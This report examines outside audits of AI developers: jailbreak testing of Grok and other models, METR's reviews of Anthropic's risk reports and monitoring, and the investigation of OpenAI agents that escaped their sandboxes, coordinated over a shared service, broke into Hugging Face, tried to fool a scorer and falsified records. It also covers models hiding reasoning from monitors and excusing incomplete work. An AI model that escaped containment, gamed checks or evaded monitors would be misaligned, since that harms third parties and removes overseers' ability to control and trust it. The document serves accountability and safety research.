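The European Commission had not decided its case by 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An outside reviewer who checked only the risks X listed would have missed the image tool.

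The company has also contested who is responsible. In July it sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child abuse material, while facing lawsuits that blamed xAI itself, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. It also challenged a Minnesota ban on AI-generated fake nudes as a violation of the US constitution. A federal judge left the ban in force while that case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

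### Fixing examples and fixing the cause

A failure in an AI model rarely has a definite location, unlike a missing bolt on a Boeing aircraft, which a mechanic can fit and an inspector can check. The model has learned its behaviour from a huge number of examples, and no single line of code determines which photographs it may alter. A developer usually responds to a reported failure by training the model on more examples of the right response, or by adding a separate filter that checks requests or results. Either repair should work on the reported requests and others that closely resemble them, but its effect on other requests is hard to predict.

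Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that X's changes stopped some of the more obvious requests, but users could still get deepfakes by asking differently. This was possibly because Grok did not reliably apply a general rule against sexualising a real person without consent, a problem that blocking common phrases would not fix.

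Suppose an auditor sends 200 dangerous requests to the invented company's chemistry model, chosen at random from a much larger collection, and the filter misses 40. The company blocks those 40, so the filter will catch all 200 if the auditor sends them again. Suppose the repair also catches a quarter of the other requests that the filter used to miss. The failure rate has then fallen from 20% to 15%, and a new random sample of 200 will produce about 30 failures. The company can still honestly report that it has fixed every example the auditor gave it.

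A retest therefore needs new cases, which the developer should not see beforehand. It also needs enough of them. If a safeguard fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts falls to 5% when the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 attempts without a failure, a tester can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. On a service that receives a million such requests, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 failures.

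Testers also have to use the version that customers use. Amazon complained that Raji and Buolamwini had tested outdated software, and AI developers can change a model or its filters without telling anyone outside the company. Grok's safeguards differed between X and the separate Grok service, between paying and other users, and between countries. A tester who found no failures with a subscriber's account on X in London would learn little about what someone using the separate service in another country could do. Retest reports should therefore give the version, date, account type, country, number of attempts and the tester's definition of failure.

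### Tests of safeguards against weapons misuse

A failure rate for ordinary requests is a poor measure of protection against someone trying to build a weapon. Such a person can keep trying until something works, then reuse or share the method. Testers therefore look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and measure how much effort it takes to find one.

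The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI safeguards and helps developers improve them. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The arrangement is much more cooperative than a court case. The developer can repair a weakness before criminals find it, and the testers can keep the details of the attack method private.

AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, however, its experts took 40 times as long to find one in a leading model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a huge stride but acknowledged that protection still varied between companies.

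The 40-fold increase is encouraging, but it does not measure the effect of any particular repair, because AISI compared two different models. To test a repair, AISI would have to attack the same model before and after the change, using experts of similar skill who had not learned which methods to avoid.

In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies said that finding a way around one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the improvement in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, such as extra training or separate filters that flag harmful conversations, rather than to the models becoming more capable.

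If Davies is right, developers cannot expect the weaker safeguards to improve by themselves as models advance. The five hours and ten minutes also show that the developer made its repairs in an unusual order. It had put its strongest protection where a failure could kill the most people, whereas states and factories often started with the easiest work. As a result, someone who checks only biological requests could think the model as a whole is much safer than it is.

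By July 2026, an outside test could clearly separate the best-protected models from the worst. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, attacked four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the aim was to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology. The announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports the results.

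| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still have had weaknesses despite a result of zero. Applying the formula for clean retests to the 1,000 random attacks suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks of that kind would work. The formula gives no limit for methods outside FAR.AI's collection, and AISI's experts had succeeded against every earlier system they tried. FAR.AI calls its test a floor, meaning the least that a safeguard should withstand.

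The techniques that xAI and Google failed to block were public, and other developers already defend against them, so blocking them did not require a scientific breakthrough. A lack of capacity, the explanation Chayes and Chayes would look for, is hard to believe, especially for Google. Stronger filters can slow a product down and block legitimate questions, and a company may decide that the extra safety is not worth annoying customers. Attackers can then use the weaker model, which limits how much Anthropic's and OpenAI's repairs can protect the public.

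FAR.AI also published a minimum standard that lists the kinds of attack a model should withstand. Developers can use the list to decide what to repair, but less conscientious ones could use it to prepare for the tests, so future testers will need attacks that are not on it.

### Releasing a model with known weaknesses

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system in its report, so a developer that refused to release any model with one could not have released any of them. Developers instead argue for using several layers of protection and continuing to repair them after release. A company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter both requests and answers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. When someone gets past these protections, the company repairs the layer that failed and checks whether anyone else has used the same method.

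Layered safeguards are powerful if they fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests, only 0.1% get past all three when the failures are unrelated, but 10% do when every layer misses the same requests. Real systems fall somewhere between, because a disguise that gets a request past one layer will often help it past another. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system, since multiplying the miss rates from separate tests would make it look much safer than it is.

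How well continuous repair works depends on how quickly the developer hears about a failure and how much harm occurs before it responds. An image that a user has already shared stays in circulation after the developer repairs the model, and instructions for a weapon may be impossible to retract. The argument for continuous repair is therefore strongest when a failure is rare, the developer is likely to notice it, and the first successful attack does limited damage.

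xAI was right that no developer can stop all abuse. But Reuters was not looking for an obscure weakness when it got images from 29 of 43 plain requests, many weeks after the first public complaints. xAI could have made its argument much stronger by giving the Amsterdam court a failure rate and the tests behind it. The judges would then have had to ask how many times Offlimits had tried before it got its video.

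## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reuters and FAR.AI attacked working safeguards and counted how often they failed. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has audited a developer's written argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is harder to measure. METR has piloted risk assessments with five large AI companies, including OpenAI. Its reviews of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cover four reports from 2025 and 2026.

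METR can't order a company to do anything, but Anthropic quickly improved its arguments when METR objected to them. Anthropic's changes to its testing and monitoring took longer, and it is unclear how many of them METR caused.

### How METR grades an argument

Anthropic's risk reports describe how its models could contribute to a catastrophe and how likely it thinks this is. Anthropic released the first one as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments it wrote for itself. The first two reports that METR reviewed covered sabotage, such as a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data.

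METR grades each of its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about one of the claims but does not undermine the main conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the main conclusion, and METR found none in either sabotage report.

A company can respond to an objection by correcting its argument or by fixing its system. Suppose the invented chemistry company claims in a risk report that its filter stops every request about nerve agents, and an auditor objects. The company could correct the report to admit that the filter fails when users split a request over several messages. Its managers and customers would be better informed, but the filter would still miss split requests until somebody fixed it.

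### The pilot review of 2025

METR began its first review in August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft report on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Both organizations revised their documents several times before publishing in October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic resolved more than the difference between these totals. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low.

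METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, some of them about the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Monitoring software reads this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

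Anthropic revised the report and suggested steps to avoid such pressure in future models. It later described how it had addressed the problem in the published documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5. METR's question, asked while reviewing a document, had exposed a mistake in Anthropic's understanding of its own training. METR had less success checking the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

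### What Anthropic changed in March 2026

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic shared a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the report six days later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) therefore has two versions, one for the original report and one for the revision. METR published both on 12 March, when it still expected Anthropic to update the public report. The counts below come from the issues listed in each version.

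| METR's grade | Original report | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | 0 |
| Significant | 8 | 6 |
| Minor | 15 | 9 |
| Resolved through private correspondence | 3 | 2 |

METR removed all nine issues because Anthropic had changed the text of its report. Two of the issues were significant. In the first, Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the way a model might acquire dangerous goals, and METR replied that such goals could also come from other stages of training. In the second, Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, so nobody could test whether Opus 4.6 had them. For two of the minor issues, METR objected only that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning.

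METR also dropped an objection about Opus 4.6's habit of excusing incomplete work, for example by calling a problem "directionally correct". METR had thought the habit was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it knew of no apparent attempts to mislead a monitor. Anthropic satisfied METR on this point by improving the report's argument without changing the model, and the second version of the review still lists the habit among the model's misaligned behaviours.

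Of the six significant issues that remained, five were about weak evidence:

- Three concerned the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected models to recognise many of the tests as artificial, which it calls evaluation awareness, and a model that knows it is in a test may behave better than usual.
- One was that Anthropic had not directly measured how well the model could reason without writing anything down.
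- Another was that Anthropic had relied on the same doubtful tests to dismiss three of its eight routes to sabotage.

Anthropic could have addressed some of these issues by weakening its claims, but supporting the claims as written required new experiments, which would have taken more than six days. The sixth issue would have been easy to fix. METR wanted Anthropic to state that its assessment assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, as Anthropic had done in its 2025 report.

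METR's recommendations for testing and safeguards were the same in both versions, and only one of the 15 claims it graded received a better grade after the revision. The revision still mattered, because managers use arguments like the report's to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and a gap in the reasoning can lead to a bad decision. But the fall from 23 open issues to 15 doesn't measure how much safer Opus 4.6 had become.

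METR marked an issue as resolved when Anthropic had privately given it satisfactory information that was not in the report, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment. Anthropic also told METR privately that one set of experiments, on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive but slightly more worried about mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

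METR accepted the main conclusion in both versions, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to release a model for the first time does not have that kind of evidence.

### The survey of 16 employees

In the sabotage report, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to show that Opus 4.6 could not do a junior researcher's job. It reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. METR pointed out that three of them had originally thought this was likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them. METR recommended tests that could set an upper limit on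 the model's abilities.

In May, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's wider February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, in AI or any other field, and again used a staff survey as evidence. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at judging this sort of question. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

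METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A weak method that gave the right answer for Opus 4.6 might give the wrong one for the more capable models Anthropic would have to judge later. But a company can easily dismiss criticism of its method when its conclusion was right, because fixing the method seems less urgent.

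METR then wrote an updated review to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* kept the central finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommends that readers use its original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is good practice because, if an auditor published only its final review, a company that corrected a careless draft would look as reliable as one that had been careful from the start.

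METR had also asked for more finely graded answers and for leading indicators, measures that give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic has since created an index that rates AI's part in each kind of research work on a six-level scale. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August 2026 Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human oversight, in 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. The index is far more informative than a vote among 16 people on whether AI can replace a researcher, although Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

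### Monitoring Anthropic's own agents

Of METR's March recommendations, the easiest to trace is the one on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Monitoring covered about 10% of its use, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. By August, according to Business Today, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company said a monitor checked every action before it was carried out. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards.

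This is a repair to the system, and apparently a large one. But the two figures may not cover exactly the same activity, and both come from Anthropic. The company also had its own obvious reason to expand monitoring once it had so many agents, so METR's advice may have made little difference.

Wider coverage helps only if the monitor recognises bad behaviour. The August monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions, or more than 20,000 out of over a billion that month. The reviewing system sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. These numbers could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitors missed a lot.

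METR had recommended deliberate attacks on the monitoring, and ran such a test itself. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the attacks almost immediately with that access. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

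This conclusion is reassuring only while models have to write their plans down. In the March review, METR mentioned preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was turned off. Evasion would also be harder to notice if training had taught a model to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, the problem that came to light in 2025.

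By August, Anthropic was describing its monitoring in much more detail. An appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models, and includes evaluations of the automated system and a list of its limitations. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which was METR's main objection in March. Acknowledging this makes the argument more honest, but only new tests can show how much the models' behaviour depends on evaluation awareness.

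### A speed-up of almost two

Anthropic's 186-page August report included bad news. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse. METR's strongest criticism was about how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

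Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. A speed-up of slightly less than twofold would therefore give it more time to take these measures.

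In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR had also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

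At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes two years of progress in about one year and five and a half days. No one can measure research progress that precisely. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

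METR published this review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After examining internal data for about 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

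Anthropic's August report covered models only up to 15 July, so the October estimate does not prove it wrong. That cutoff is presumably why METR judged the July models separately and more cautiously.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

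Anthropic thus accepted the practical result without accepting METR's point about the July models. If it now takes the security and monitoring measures it planned, its stated reason will matter little. But it did not have to explain why its wording in August was more confident in public than in private. Readers of the next report will want to know whether the same gap exists there. They will also need to check the definitions, because Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research between the February and August reports.

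### Vetoes and redactions

METR sees confidential material, so Anthropic reviews what METR writes before publication. The terms have changed several times.

| METR's review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions, one interview | Review under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
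| March 2026 | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to questions | Redaction and veto | Details in one minor issue |
| October 2026 | The internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October 2026 review covered a different part of the August report, the section on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review.

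Anthropic evidently did not veto any of these four reviews, but that is weak evidence about how it would use the power, since the public would not see a vetoed review. In March 2026, Anthropic provided a partial safeguard by letting METR say publicly that it was working on the review, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

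Anthropic redacted far more in the November review than in any earlier one, even though METR's right to disclose redactions was explicit by then. The likely reason is that METR had seen far more confidential material, including training metrics, scores for unreleased models and internal forecasts. A reviewer who reads only a report has little confidential information to reveal. Giving an auditor better access can therefore leave the public with a smaller share of the evidence.

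McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping other developers is serious, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to every competitor. But it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

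METR could freely publish its main judgements about risk, along with a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic did not use redactions to hide METR's unwelcome conclusions, but they left readers unable to decide whether they agreed with them. For example, Rodriguez reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent auditor might have reached a different view from the same data.

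One solution is to show the full evidence to someone who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see the unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary. Bank supervision already works roughly like this, since the Federal Reserve can act on confidential records.

### Who chooses the reviewer

METR depends on donations and does not accept payment for its reviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. AI companies do give it free access to their models, which it also needs for its other research. It reviewed Anthropic by invitation, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it again, so METR has some reason to be gentle. Its findings in May and November suggest that it has mostly not softened its reviews, although outsiders can't know what it might have written if its access were guaranteed.

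In October 2026 Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators, with three tiers of access and some evaluators embedded in the company. METR's autumn reviews do not test this arrangement, because Jurkovic and colleagues started work before the announcement and did not have the access it describes, and McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from the embedded programme. An embedded evaluator could follow a repair as Anthropic makes it, instead of asking months later whether it happened. But working beside the same colleagues every day could make it harder for the evaluator to publish something they would dislike.

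Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can already commission a review independently of the company's managers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. A reviewer appointed by the trust would have less reason to worry about the managers' reaction, especially if the trust also decided what the managers could redact.

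## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software when many of them got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigate how the agents had behaved. The investigators saw a lot of raw evidence, but the agreed terms excluded OpenAI's repairs from the investigation. In September another agent got past the new restrictions.

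### The first repair, in early July

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and most were supposed to have no contact with one another. But they shared an internal service for downloading software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note there on 12 May asking for a file it needed, and other agents began leaving messages. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not understand its significance.

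OpenAI's technical report describes another missed chance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test who were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Staff treated the crash as a security incident, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had exploited, and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way onto the internet and set up another message board.

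OpenAI had closed one route by repairing the service, but it had not changed the agents' behaviour, and they still had the same reasons to look for other routes. A developer makes a similar partial fix when it blocks only the prompts an auditor reports. The model behind most of the activity had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded it for probing its surroundings. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, so a quick retest would not have revealed the problem.

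The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. It said in August that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had expanded the monitoring since July and studied this incident closely, so detecting this escape would be weaker evidence that the monitoring works than detecting a new one.

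### What the investigators could see and ask

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed terms with OpenAI for their investigation on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out what the terms allowed.

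The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. It listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The terms left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had reached, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remediation were any good. An auditor of the invented chemistry company, working on similar terms, could have read a week of conversations about nerve agents but could not have assessed the plan to fix the filter. The terms also left out three subjects that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind:

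- whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour and how to correct it

Within these limits, the investigators had good access. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, as well as 1.2 million message board entries. Nine of its researchers answered questions. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had cut off access to the model after the incident.

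When a company chooses which records an auditor sees, relevant ones may be missing. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check is effective and takes little work, so other auditors could copy it, but it could not reveal agents that had misbehaved without using the board.

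The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models to analyse the evidence. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions they had noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also made some changes to the draft's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

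The investigators had far less time than METR later had to study research speed at Anthropic, but they could publish much more of what they found. This may be because agents' messages reveal less to competitors than training data and forecasts do.

### What they found

About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks. The test asked each agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code, but the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

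The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to produce the codes and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This matters for repairs because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has them and is trying to fool the scorer.

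The investigators and OpenAI appear to disagree about whether agents succeeded in altering records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record, always in small and obvious experiments. OpenAI states in its technical report, published the same day, that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts. But it matters which records an agent can alter, because OpenAI was about to rely much more on monitors that read records of this kind. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

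The investigators' precise numbers make their findings look more certain than they are. Semafor compared the length of the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no specific case of it lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them.

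Critics argued that three people and six days were too few, and that an investigation should not be called independent when the company limits its questions, can redact its report and decides whether to invite the investigators back. The investigators acknowledged many of these limits, but thought the exercise had set "an excellent precedent" and that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable. Their results support the value of early involvement, since the investigators corrected the account of the agents' motive while OpenAI was still working on its own report.

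The critics are right that nobody outside OpenAI had the job of assessing the repairs. Cotra, who knew the evidence well, told Axios afterwards that concentrating only on securing test environments was a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives would be much more capable in six months. This is a serious doubt about the remediation, but the investigation's terms had not let the investigators test it.

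### OpenAI's commitments in August

OpenAI described its plans in its technical report and in two posts. In the earlier post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. The technical report lists many repairs under "Changes made", but often follows these with tools that OpenAI "is developing" or things it "will" do. The table sorts the main commitments by what OpenAI's wording supports.

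| Commitment | Status in late August | Who had checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate agents more strictly from the internet and from internal systems | Under way; OpenAI had still not moved many workloads to the new setup | OpenAI's own security testers |
| Monitor the reasoning and actions of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests | Done, according to OpenAI; wider coverage under way | OpenAI, partly by testing monitors on records of the incident |
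| Alert staff to the most serious violations, and pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm | Done, according to OpenAI | Nobody named |
| Shut down severe cases without waiting for a person | Intended | Nothing yet to check |
| Train agents to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents | Under way | OpenAI |
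| Define which warnings staff must escalate, and who can stop or restart a run | Under way | Nobody named |
| Pause reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks | Done | Nobody named |
| Hold the largest planned training run until there is more evidence of safe behaviour | In force | Nobody named |

Two internal bodies, a group of OpenAI's safety leaders and a safety committee of its foundation's board, oversaw the work as a whole. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings about the incident and suggested improvements, but OpenAI did not say that CrowdStrike had tested the finished repairs. For one repair, OpenAI worked with JFrog, the outside company that makes the software behind the shared service, to reproduce the flaws the agents had exploited and validate the patches.

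OpenAI acted on these promises. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and the pauses delayed its research. But OpenAI decided for itself when to end the pause, whereas Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before it could build more planes.

Hugging Face had asked OpenAI for more than it received. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, chief executive Clément Delangue wanted $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and the release of the attack's details for others to study. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a program for defenders and published its report. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report omitted the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents and contained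 less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own account.

### Astra and the September escape

On 3 September, eight days after publishing the technical report, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists several of the promised measures, including stricter isolation and monitoring of all the model's internal work. It also describes a new alignment test that such a model must pass before staff can use it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

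OpenAI had extended its monitoring to far more work just as the monitors were becoming easier to fool. According to the same document, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before release. In 29.2% of attempts, Astra carried out an unauthorised attack by planting malicious code in software that others rely on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have realised that it was in a simulation, so the figures don't measure the risk to ordinary customers. But the July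 agents had also been working without those safeguards, so the result is relevant to OpenAI's internal testing.

On 9 September OpenAI added caveats to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety documentation. OpenAI clarified how one of its tests related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident, and warned that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

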